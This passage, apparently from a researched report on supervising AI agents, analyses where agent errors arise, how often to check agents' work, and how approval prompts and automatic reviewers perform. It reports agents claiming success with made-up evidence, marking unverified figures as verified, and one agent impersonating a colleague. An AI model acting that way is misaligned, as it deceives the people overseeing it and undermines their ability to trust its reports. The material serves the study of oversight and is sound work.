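The arithmetic also goes wrong in the other direction, because an agent that has made one mistake may be much more likely to make another. In one of the runs, an agent had to create a shared folder in a system directory. It tried to use sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". The program was missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. It created the folder somewhere else, gave it the right owner and access rules, and checked them.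 These steps made sense given its mistaken belief, but they were useless for the task. False premises like this one caused 31% of the errors that decided failed runs, more than any other cause.

At the same error rate, an agent completes more runs without error if its errors come in groups. Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are wrong, but the wrong actions come ten at a time, each group following from one false belief. A new group then starts about once in 1,000 actions, and the chance of an error-free run of 100 actions is about 90%, compared with 37% if errors were independent. When a run goes wrong, correcting the first mistake would prevent most of the others.

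### Where errors enter and when they show

The 1,794 runs come from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through typed commands. Zhao, Li and colleagues used seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each in three different agent programs. A language model drafted the notes, and for every failed run two people read the whole record and settled the labels. They marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

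| Point in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Agent no longer recovers | about 12 |
| First visible sign, where there was one | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

One agent had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, it tried to move into the repository's folder, but the command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built the whole site in the wrong place. The problem appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository and got a message that it wasn't in one.

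In the median failed run, the agent could still recover for only one step after the decisive error. This period looks longer in the table because a minority of runs stayed recoverable for much longer, including 239 for more than ten steps. Once recovery was no longer possible, only 18% of agents stopped soon afterwards. About a quarter tried to repair the wrong problem, typically for another 21 steps. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success with made-up evidence, usually starting at or after the point where it could no longer recover.

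The people who labelled these runs knew how they had ended, which can make a mistake look more decisive than it was. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) partly avoids this by continuing coding runs many times from different points and measuring how the chance of success changes. In its 47 runs, the median decisive step came 28% of the way through, or about step 7 of 27. The point of no return came a median of six steps after that. No agent lost the task only at its last step.

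Failures are hard to trace back to early errors. *TrajAudit* (2026), a system for automatically diagnosing failed coding runs, located 54–57% of decisive errors from the middle of a run but only 19–26% of those from the first fifth. Of its wrong answers, 81% pointed to a step after the actual error. An early mistake is often part of a plan, and nothing looks wrong until the agent acts on it.

Errors also entered early when several agents worked together. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. They looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure, and for the symptom, which they define as the step where the agents gave the faulty result as final or the run ended. In the 88 runs from Who&When, a collection of failures on research questions and the only runs covered by the timing figures, the fault entered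 at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between fault and symptom was 67% of the run. The median gap was 5.5 steps, and the longest was 126.

Many runs showed signs of trouble long before the symptom, which by definition comes near the end. The large gap therefore does not mean that errors were undetectable for two-thirds of the run.

### Evidence that agents had and did not use

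In 68 of the 95 runs, or 72%, something in the record contradicted the error before the symptom appeared. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the error first occurred. The agents acted on it in only seven runs.

| What happened to the contrary evidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |
| An agent received it and never mentioned it | 41 |
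| No agent received it | 1 |

The agents therefore had the evidence but ignored it in 60 of the 68 runs (88%). In one case, an agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the figures were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs. Four of the responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. When an agent noticed that it was stuck in a loop, it typically changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop.

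These figures have several limits. A language model, Claude, did all the annotation, and Wang, Wen and colleagues have not yet compared its labels with those of people using the same protocol. People had labelled a decisive step in the Who&When runs for a different purpose, and Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of it in 52 of 88 cases. When the two differed by more, Claude usually chose an earlier step, as expected from its instructions. The agent systems are also older than today's. Finally, the study includes only failed runs, so it would have missed any in which an agent corrected an error and went on to succeed. It is therefore unsurprising that the study found no fully effective response to an error.

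Zhao, Li and colleagues compared failed runs with successful ones. Visible signs of an error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. (This 72% is a different measure from the 72% for contrary evidence.) Agents responded to at least one sign before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones. Harder tasks may produce signs that are harder to interpret, so the comparison doesn't prove that a response would have saved the failed runs. But it suggests that showing an agent more information won't help much if it ignores what it already has.

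A separate reviewer might do better. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have found the problem in 74% of their runs, although they didn't test this. Zhang and colleagues tested independent review by giving a second model access to the finished work and letting the coding agent act on its findings. The average success rate rose by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on one benchmark and 3.9 to 6.6 on the other. This gain is a more realistic guide to what a reviewer adds than the 74%, though the two aren't directly comparable because the gain is averaged over all tasks, including those the agent would have solved anyway.

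Catching an error during the run is harder. Zhao, Li and colleagues gave a model the beginning of a run and asked whether the agent was already past recovery. Its yes answers were right 82% of the time, but it found at most 29% of the runs that were past recovery and rarely gave advance warning. It did better when it could see the task's requirements, catching 22% of the errors in which the agent had ignored a requirement, up from 3%. A person or model checking an agent's work partway through needs the original request to compare it with.

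### Early checks and saved states

These results support checking early. Half of the failed coding runs had reached their decisive error by step 7. In a run of 27 steps, a check at that point could prevent up to 20 steps of wasted work. A check at step 20 could catch later errors, but it would save at most seven steps. But one early check isn't enough, because the other half of the failed runs reached their decisive error after step 7. How many checks to add depends on how much each one burdens the person.

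Checking after a fixed number of steps is also crude. An agent often loses its chance to recover on its own within a step or two of an error, so a check every ten steps will usually come too late for that recovery. A person may still be able to rescue the run, because "no longer recovers" means only that the agent did not find its own way back. For example, someone could tell the agent that it is in the wrong folder, though it may have to redo some work.

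It is better to check just before the agent starts to rely on an important assumption. The agent has to state the assumption, because its work so far may not show an early mistake. In the shop, the checkpoint at the list of 300 pairs serves this purpose if the agent also shows its matching rule. A progress report that it had read 10,000 records would come just as early but would not show the rule.

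A check that finds an error must also lead to the right repair. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so a restored agent would probably have repeated the error. In the remaining four, the error had spread to shared information, which restoring the agent's own state would not correct.

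Restoring the agent to an earlier state also does not undo its effects on other systems. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 steps reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent would not have changed the account's name back, and the agent might have made the same choice again.

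The shop's manager would face both problems after a bad merge. A backup could restore the deleted customer records, but the agent would delete them again if it still treated a shared name and address as proof of a duplicate. The manager would have to correct that rule before letting the agent continue.

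## Calculating how often to check a long task

A check partway through a long task limits how much work an error can spoil, but it takes time even when nothing is wrong. Under simple assumptions, a formula gives the interval between checks that minimizes the total time spent checking and redoing work.

### Deriving the best interval

Suppose a task has n steps and the agent gets each step wrong with probability ε. Errors are independent, and a wrong step spoils everything after it. After every k steps somebody checks the work, which takes as much work as c steps. The check catches any error, and if there is one, the agent redoes all the steps since the previous check.

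One attempt at a stretch, including the check, costs k + c. The agent gets all k steps right with probability (1 − ε)^k, so it needs 1/(1 − ε)^k attempts on average. The task has n/k stretches, which makes the total cost:

**T(k) = (n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)^(−k)**

Dividing by n gives the cost per step, (1 + c/k) × (1 − ε)^(−k). As k grows, the first factor falls because there are fewer checks, and the second rises because the agent redoes more work. The minimum is easiest to find from the logarithm, ln(1 + c/k) + βk, where β = −ln(1 − ε) is almost equal to ε when errors are rare. The slope is zero when k(k + c) = c/β, and solving for k gives:

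**k\* = ½ × (√(c² + 4c/β) − c)**

The best whole number is one of the two on either side of k\*. When errors are rare and checks are cheap, the formula is close to √(c/ε). Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove this rule for AI agents. It gives the following intervals:

| Error rate per step | Check costs 1 step | 4 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | 4.0 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
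| 1% | 9.5 | 18.0 | 32.7 |
| 0.1% | 31.1 | 61.3 | 118.7 |

The short version is inaccurate when errors are common and checks take a lot of work. In the top right-hand case, it gives 18 steps instead of 11.6.

When each check takes four steps, cutting the error rate from 4.9% to 0.1% lengthens the best interval from about 7 steps to about 61. The interval grows roughly ninefold, although the agent makes only one-fiftieth as many errors. Each check is also less likely to reveal an error, because about 30% of seven-step stretches contain one at the higher error rate, while only 6% of 61-step stretches do at the lower rate.

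The interval only needs to be roughly right. If the error rate is 4.9% and each check takes as much work as four steps, any interval from 5 to 10 steps requires at most 4% more work than the best interval. Large mistakes in estimating the error rate matter more, especially underestimates. Someone who believed that this agent's error rate was 1% would check every 18 steps, which would take about 35% more work than necessary. The opposite mistake, checking an agent with a 1% error rate every seven steps, would take about 15% more.

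The hardest number to choose may be c, because it compares a person's time with an agent's. Suppose an agent's step takes 10 seconds and a person's check takes two minutes. If both kinds of time count equally, c is 12. With an error rate of 0.1%, the person should then check every 104 steps, or about every 17 minutes. If a minute of the person's attention is worth ten minutes of the agent's work, c is 120 and the interval rises to about 49 minutes.

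When errors come in groups, each caused by one false belief, ε should be the rate at which new groups start, because a check that corrects the belief removes the whole group.

### The rule for saving a computer's work

The square root comes from the older problem of how often to save a long computation. A computation that runs for weeks on many machines will probably crash, so its operators save its state at intervals and restart from the latest save. J. W. Young published a formula for the best interval in 1974, and J. Daly refined it in 2006.

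*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) gives a short derivation. If each save takes time C and the interval between saves is T, saving uses a fraction C/T of the time. Crashes come once every μ on average, and each destroys about half an interval of work, so they waste a fraction T/(2μ). The total is lowest when these fractions are equal, which gives T = √(2Cμ). Daly's version adds restart time, which makes little difference when restarts are quick and crashes are rare.

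Operators still use this rule as a benchmark. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies it to the training of a language model on a cluster with 504 GPUs. In the main phase, a save took about 18 seconds and runs ended abnormally once every 56 hours, so the best interval between saves was 45 minutes. The operators saved every 133.5 minutes, and saving and lost work together took up 2.2% of the time, compared with a minimum of about 1.3% under the formula. In a later phase, they saved every 81.5 minutes when 58 would have been best, and lost only an extra 0.1% of the time.

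A crash is obvious immediately, but an agent that makes a mistake usually keeps working until the next check. It then has to redo all the work since the previous check, whereas a crash loses only half an interval's work on average. This difference removes the factor of 2 from Young's formula and makes the best interval about 30% shorter.

Computers make silent errors too, for example when a bit flips in memory. Aupy and colleagues point out that if nobody verifies the state before saving it, the latest save may already contain the error. The operators then need an older save, and if they have kept too few, they must start again from the beginning. The researchers recommend verifying the work just before some of the saves. If saving takes less time than verifying, it makes sense to save several times between verifications and go back only as far as the last good save.

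That arrangement suits agents, since copying some files takes a moment and a person's check may take minutes. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from failures while training agents, reduces the delay further by saving while the language model composes its next response. After each command, it compares the expected time needed to redo the work with how long saving would continue after the response is ready.

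### Testing the rule on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested the formula with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps. At each step, the model had to multiply a number by a constant, add another constant and keep the last 16 digits. Its error rate was 4.9% per step on separate calibration chains. A program checked the results without error, and the researchers counted each check as equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 steps.

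The best measured intervals were 4, 8 and 16 steps, although the formula gives 4.0, 7.1 and 11.6. The difference comes from the length of the chains. Only intervals of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 divide 16 steps evenly, and on that grid the formula predicts these total costs:

| Steps between checks | Check costs 1 step | 4 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.6 | 84.1 | 286.0 |
| 2 | 26.5 | 53.1 | 159.2 |
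| 4 | **24.5** | 39.1 | 97.8 |
| 8 | 26.9 | **35.9** | 71.7 |
| 16 | 38.0 | 44.7 | **71.5** |

In the last column, intervals of 8 and 16 are almost tied, so that result is weak evidence for the formula. The model also did a little better than expected over 16 steps, needing an average of 2.08 attempts instead of the forecast 2.23, which favoured the longest interval. In a very long task, checking every 12 steps would give a total about 5% lower than either interval. In a chain of 16, it would leave four steps at the end that needed their own check, and each check adds so much that the total would rise to about 76.

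The other forecasts were close. For checks every four steps, with each check at a cost of one, the researchers predicted a total cost of 24.4 and measured 24.2. They also fixed a rule for choosing between several methods, including repeated sampling and checks on single steps, before trying them on 100 new chains. Under this rule, they selected a check every four steps, which had the lowest cost of the methods that got at least 90% of chains correct, the target. It failed on one chain.

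Arithmetic suits the formula well because every answer is either right or wrong and the model can make a fresh attempt after a failure. Even so, the error rate varied sharply from one number to another. If the chance of an error always stays between two limits, including after a rollback, the expected cost still lies between the formula's results for those limits, even if errors are not independent.

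A stronger model may be able to do the whole task in one go. Zhao, Guo and colleagues linked mathematics problems into chains of 16, with each problem using the previous answer. GPT-6 Astra got every problem right in 64 of 70 chains when it solved each chain in a single call, and in all 70 when it solved one problem at a time and a second call checked each answer.

The checks probably mattered more than dividing the task into steps. When the model worked one problem at a time without checks and reread the full history at each step, it got every link right in only 65 chains. But the checked version also gave the model less to read, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

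Checking every link was also more checking than such a reliable model needed. If the errors in the single calls were spread evenly over the links, 64 correct chains out of 70 would correspond to an error rate of about 0.6% per link. If a perfect check took as much work as one step, the formula would give a single check at the end of the 16 links.

### Finding the first wrong step

The formula assumes that the agent redoes a whole stretch after a failed check. The participants in Zhou and colleagues' study instead found the first wrong step and had the agent continue from there, which left less work to redo. In the researchers' model, the person likewise confirms the result, diagnoses the error, corrects the agent and waits for it to redo the work. To diagnose the error, the person inspects only the steps since the last check, one by one.

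Suppose the person knows that the work is right up to step i and will next check it after step j. The expected time needed to finish is:

**confirmation time + P(no error) × best time from j + sum over m of [P(first error is at m) × (diagnosis from i + 1 to m + correction + redoing m to j + best time from m − 1)]**

Here m stands for each step where the first error could occur. The equation is recursive because the best time from one point depends on the best times from others. A program can solve it by working backwards from the end of the task.

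Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with five steps, which the agent gets right with probabilities of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. The calculation leaves out the time taken to explain the correction, because every error needs a correction wherever the checks fall.

If the first four steps are known to be right, only the last needs checking. The person takes one unit of time to check it. In 15% of cases it is wrong, so the person takes another unit to diagnose the error, the agent takes one more to redo the step, and the person has to check it again. The expected time x therefore satisfies x = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + x), which gives about 1.5 units.

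Once three steps are known to be right, the person can check after each of the two remaining steps or only after the last. The same method gives about 3.0 units for two checks and 2.4 for one, so it is better to let the agent finish before checking.

The published schedule also has checks after steps 2 and 3, but the equation does not support the one after step 3. Once step 2 is verified, the expected time is 3.7 units with that check and 3.2 with a single check at the end. The example still shows how the method works, but its schedule is less reliable.

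When the person finds the first error, the agent redoes about half the stretch on average, as it would after a crash. This moves the best interval back towards Young's longer one, although time spent on diagnosis shortens it. For a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule in Zhou and colleagues' model was a check after nearly every step when the agent's accuracy was 70% or less, and a single check at the end when it was 99%. Young's formula gives a similar interval at 99%, about 14 steps, because a confirmation in that simulation took as long as redoing a step.

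The model can also use a different accuracy for each step. When Zhou and colleagues made four steps in the middle of the task less reliable than the others, the model put more of the checks there, which checking at a fixed interval can't do.

### What happened when people used the schedule

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised an agent that shopped online, edited images and played Overcooked, a cooking game. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps. Each person did each kind of task under both schedules, with different content but an error in the same position.

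The average completion time fell by 13.5%, from 264.7 seconds to 228.9. It fell by 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. People spent more total time confirming results, but each confirmation was 38% faster because they had less to review. They also spent less time on diagnosis and on waiting for the agent to redo work.

The benefit depended heavily on where the error was. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, seven preferred a check at the end and two had no preference.

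The simulated agent showed prepared screens at fixed speeds, and every trial in the comparison contained a planted error. At the accuracies the researchers used to set the schedules, about a third of real runs would have had no error, and the extra checks would only have made those runs longer.

The time that checks add to error-free runs matters more as agents improve. Suppose extra checks add 20 seconds to a run without errors and save 36 seconds, the experiment's average, in a run with an error. The checks save time overall only if at least 36% of runs contain an error. In a 16-step task, that means a per-step accuracy below about 97%.

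However, the decisive errors in real coding runs tended to come early, whereas the experiment spread errors across early, middle and late positions. Intermediate checks would therefore be more useful in real runs than in the experiment.

The main problem with the result is that it is based only on time, and the agent was working for nearly four-fifths of that time. A participant in a short experiment has to wait, but someone with other work can leave the agent alone. That person gains less from a shorter wait and loses more from each check, because checking interrupts their other work.

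Participants also wanted fewer checks on tasks that seemed trivial, such as shopping, even though agents often failed at them. A schedule based on real error rates can therefore feel excessive to users even when it is correct.

### When the checker misses errors

People don't catch every error when they check work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues found in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) that people reading an agent's record missed small errors with large effects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

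Checking more often does little to reduce the number of errors that checks miss. Suppose a task has 240 steps, the agent's error rate is 0.1% per step, and each check misses 20% of the stretches of work that contain an error. Without any checks, there is a 21% chance that the finished work contains an error. Checking every 60 steps lowers this to 4.8%, and checking every 10 steps lowers it only to 4.7%, because an error has the same one-in-five chance of getting past the next check however soon that check comes. Shorter intervals reduce rework, but they reduce missed errors only if they make each check more accurate or if later checks go back over earlier work.

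Checking the same work a second time can catch errors the first check missed. Suppose 5% of steps are wrong, and a checker accepts 20% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the right ones. About 1.1% of the accepted steps are wrong after one check, and about 0.2% after two independent checks. But if the same errors fool both checkers, the second check removes none of them.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra treated its own natural mistakes differently from answers the researchers had deliberately corrupted. A checker's record on planted errors may therefore be a poor predictor of the errors it will miss in practice.

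A quick check that misses some errors can still reduce how often thorough checks are needed. In an example from the same paper, 5% of steps are wrong and a thorough check takes as much work as two steps. With thorough checks alone, the best interval is five steps, and the total work is 1.81 times what it would be without errors or checks. Adding a quick check after every step, which takes a fifth of a step's work and misses 1% of errors, lengthens the best interval between thorough checks to 51 steps and reduces the total to 1.41 times. If the quick check missed 20% of errors, the interval would be 11 steps and the total about 1.69 times, still less than with thorough checks alone. A coding agent that runs good tests after each edit could therefore need a person much less often, provided that the person can find the errors the tests miss.

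If a later check finds an error that an earlier one missed, restoring the state saved at the last check won't remove it. The agent needs older saved states and a way to choose between them. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a system in which a reviewer examines a long run at scheduled points and can restore an earlier state. The system records how many times the agent has returned to each state without solving the problem. The reviewer can also let the agent continue but mark the case as urgent, so that the next review happens sooner.

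### When longer stretches take longer to check

The formula treats c as fixed, but a person usually needs longer to review 60 steps than six. Zhao, Guo and colleagues show that if checking time is purely proportional to the number of steps reviewed, it is best to check after every step. Waiting longer then saves no checking time and puts more work at risk.

Most checks also have a fixed part, such as opening the work and remembering what it was for. If a check takes v steps plus η for each step reviewed, the formula still holds with c replaced by v/(1 + η). For example, at an error rate of 4.9%, a fixed part of four steps gives an interval of about 7. Adding half a step of review for every step of work shortens the interval only to about 6. The time spent switching to the check therefore strongly affects how often to check, even when reading takes most of the time.

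The effect is different if each check covers everything produced so far, because later reviews then take longer. Someone reviewing a growing report, for example, may have to reread earlier chapters to judge the latest one. Luo and Ding (2026) prove in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* that, under these conditions and for a fixed number of reviews, the best gaps between reviews never get shorter as the work goes on, so the reviews are usually closest together at the start.

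The model represents an agent's uncertainty about what the person wants. A review reduces that uncertainty, which then grows with each step until the next review. The agent's output gets further from the person's wishes the longer it works alone, so one very long gap between reviews does more harm than several moderate ones, which favours equal gaps. But each review is also more burdensome than the last, which favours moving the reviews earlier.

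The result depends on uncertainty growing in the same way after every review. That may hold for a report whose later chapters are as hard to specify as its early ones. It would not hold for the online shop's database job, where the riskiest step, sending the emails, comes last.

### When the agent cannot go back

All these calculations assume that redoing work repairs the damage. If the shop's agent checks in every 61 steps and sends the emails at step 30, the check at step 61 comes too late to stop them. A shorter average interval doesn't solve this, because the agent could still send them between two checks. Even if the emails are correct, customers may get them twice if a later step in the same stretch fails and the agent rolls back and redoes the whole stretch.

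The decision to check before such an action depends on that action alone. A check is worthwhile if:

**chance that something is wrong × share of errors the check would catch × harm > cost of the check**

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the shop's emails are wrong, that sorting out the consequences would take 20 hours, and that a check would catch 80% of the problems. The check then saves about 19 minutes on average, so it is worth making if it takes 10 minutes. The calculation is much harder when the harm is a loss of privacy or of a customer's trust, which has no obvious equivalent in minutes.

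Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions of their model should include compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends concentrating attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects people other than the user.

A designer can place a check before each irreversible action, then use the formula to decide whether the reversible work in between needs more checks. In the shop, the agent would hold all the emails until the manager had checked the merged records and the message. If the manager found a mistake, the agent could restore the records from a backup and start again without having sent customers any wrong information.

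## Choosing which actions wait for approval

An approval prompt before an irreversible action is useful only if the person reading it would notice a mistake. People who see many prompts often miss mistakes, because nearly all the prompts are for harmless actions. Whoever sets up an agent therefore has to decide which few actions should wait for a person's approval, and how to control the rest.

### How approval settings work

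An agent can ask before each action, follow rules set in advance, submit its actions to an automatic reviewer, or run without checks. Most products let users combine these.

Claude Code's manual mode asks the user about actions as they come up. Users can also set standing rules that allow a kind of action, deny it or always ask about it. Deny rules apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts.

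With automatic review, a separate model checks a proposed action and allows or blocks it. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, the reviewer considers what the user wanted, the environment and the likely effect. OpenAI keeps the reviewer separate from the main agent because the main agent is optimised to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. Claude Code's version, auto mode, became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

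A sandbox is an enclosed workspace that limits which files and networks the agent can reach, so fewer of its actions need a decision. Codex has separate settings for what the agent can do and when it must ask, so it can work freely inside the sandbox and request approval only to go beyond it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a report from Anthropic that automatically approving sandboxed actions cut Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%. A sandbox can't help with an action whose purpose is to affect the outside world, such as emailing the shop's customers.

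### Sorting actions by what they could do

To choose a setting for an action, it helps to ask whether anyone could undo it, how many people or systems it would reach, and how much harm a mistake would do. Anthropic combined similar considerations in a scale of harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database (the one a business runs on) scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

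The shop's actions might sort like this:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Reach | Cost of a mistake | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read names, addresses and orders | Nothing to undo unless data leaks | The agent's workspace | Small if the data stays there | Allow |
| Merge the pairs in a copy of the database | Yes, by discarding the copy | The copy | A few minutes | Allow |
| Merge the pairs in the real database | Only from a recent backup | Customers' accounts and orders | Hours or days | Ask |
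| Email the customers | No | People outside the shop | Confusion and lost trust | Ask |
| Read payment details | Not if they leak | Customers' finances | Possibly severe | Deny |

The second row is an example of making an action safer instead of asking about it. The agent can try the merge on a copy without permission, because mistakes there don't affect the live database. The manager can then inspect the result before approving the change to the live database.

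Reading is the easiest kind of action to misclassify. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, but 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data. Both answers make sense, because reading a file doesn't change it, but nobody can take back private information once it has gone somewhere else.

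A command's name is a poor guide to its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run python3 setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Standing rules have the same weakness. Anthropic found that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules allowing any command that starts with a program such as Python. These rules are almost the same as allowing everything, so Claude Code's auto mode ignores them.

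Software can try to sort actions by their consequences instead. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model read the descriptions of 120 tools and label what each could do, such as spending money or deleting something. When a rule blocked one kind of action completely, the system failed to block 14% of the tools the rule should have covered and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. It would be safer to give the agent an account that can't open the shop's payment details.

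### What approval rates show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic takes the 97% figure as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of whether people are paying attention when they review actions. If 98% of proposed actions are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 98% of them. OpenAI reports that the automatic reviewer in Codex, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. To judge people's attention, one has to know how many of the dangerous actions they refuse.

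The contrast with plans isn't conclusive either, because plans probably need changing more often than single commands do, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a better one. But users are able to judge a plan. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked why they stepped in while an agent was working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

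In the shop, a manager can object to the matching rule as soon as they see it in a plan, but a command to delete record 4,817 doesn't show them any reason to object. Later approvals are still necessary after a plan is approved, because the agent may depart from the plan or carry it out badly.

### The planted command

Anthropic tested people's attention to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

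Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's totals give the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous ones, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. A person who clicks through prompts therefore adds almost nothing to an automatic check, even though the check misses about one dangerous command in nine.

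The result may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful, and real mistakes are often harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command. It is hard to say whether the 13.6% would be higher or lower in ordinary work.

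A fair comparison would also need to include false alarms, because a reviewer that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in this experiment. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions included a block, but that figure doesn't separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

Anthropic also sells the product, and its customers can hand over more work if they see fewer prompts. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) comments on the results. Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation that it is safe and would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

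### Why people stop reading

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this drop may come from differences between testers, since those who get through 50 prompts may never have read them closely. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the position of the planted command.

Still, older research on security warnings would predict the fall. Salerno and colleagues cite studies in which people paid less attention to warnings after seeing them repeatedly, an effect called habituation. They also cite research in which Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them. Wu and colleagues cite a 2015 brain-imaging study by Anderson and colleagues, which found that people habituated less to warnings that changed their appearance. Changing the design might hold a user's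 attention for longer, but it wouldn't make an obscure command easier to understand.

Inattention is partly reasonable. Someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and reading it carefully takes time. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees said that using an agent was no faster if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered the researchers' questions about prompts, just under half said they read them carefully, about a third skimmed them and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

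The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey were working on their own projects, unlike Anthropic's testers, but many of them also approved actions with little attention. The survey asked about seven kinds of action, including running destructive commands and reading passwords or other secrets. For each kind, between 21% and 36% of developers said they often approved it without close review, and 64% said this about at least one kind. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. This suggests that people who review code carefully aren't necessarily careful about commands. Approving a familiar action without close review can be sensible, though, so these figures don't measure how often developers made mistakes.

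Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show that awareness makes people careless, but training staff to worry about agents may do little to keep them attentive through dozens of prompts a day.

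People also turn prompts off to avoid them, so a policy of asking about every action can lead to the agent no longer asking at all. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found in a small study that 13 of 16 people used "Always Allow" just to dismiss a prompt. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips all prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the actions had been approved automatically.

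### Did people do better on real work?

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the sessions on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Unrequested harm with a severity of at least level 7 occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

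Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved people's own work, but Anthropic didn't assign people to modes at random. People may choose manual approval when they are about to change something important and auto mode for routine jobs, so the manual sessions may have been more dangerous to begin with.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they would be misleading if the system flagged one mode more readily than the other. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then appear in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto sessions, reversing the order. Anthropic has not published the flagging rates, so the comparison can't establish which mode is safer overall.

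Together, the two studies are good evidence against asking people to approve every command, but weaker evidence about people who see only a few prompts, each for an important action.

### When users write the rules

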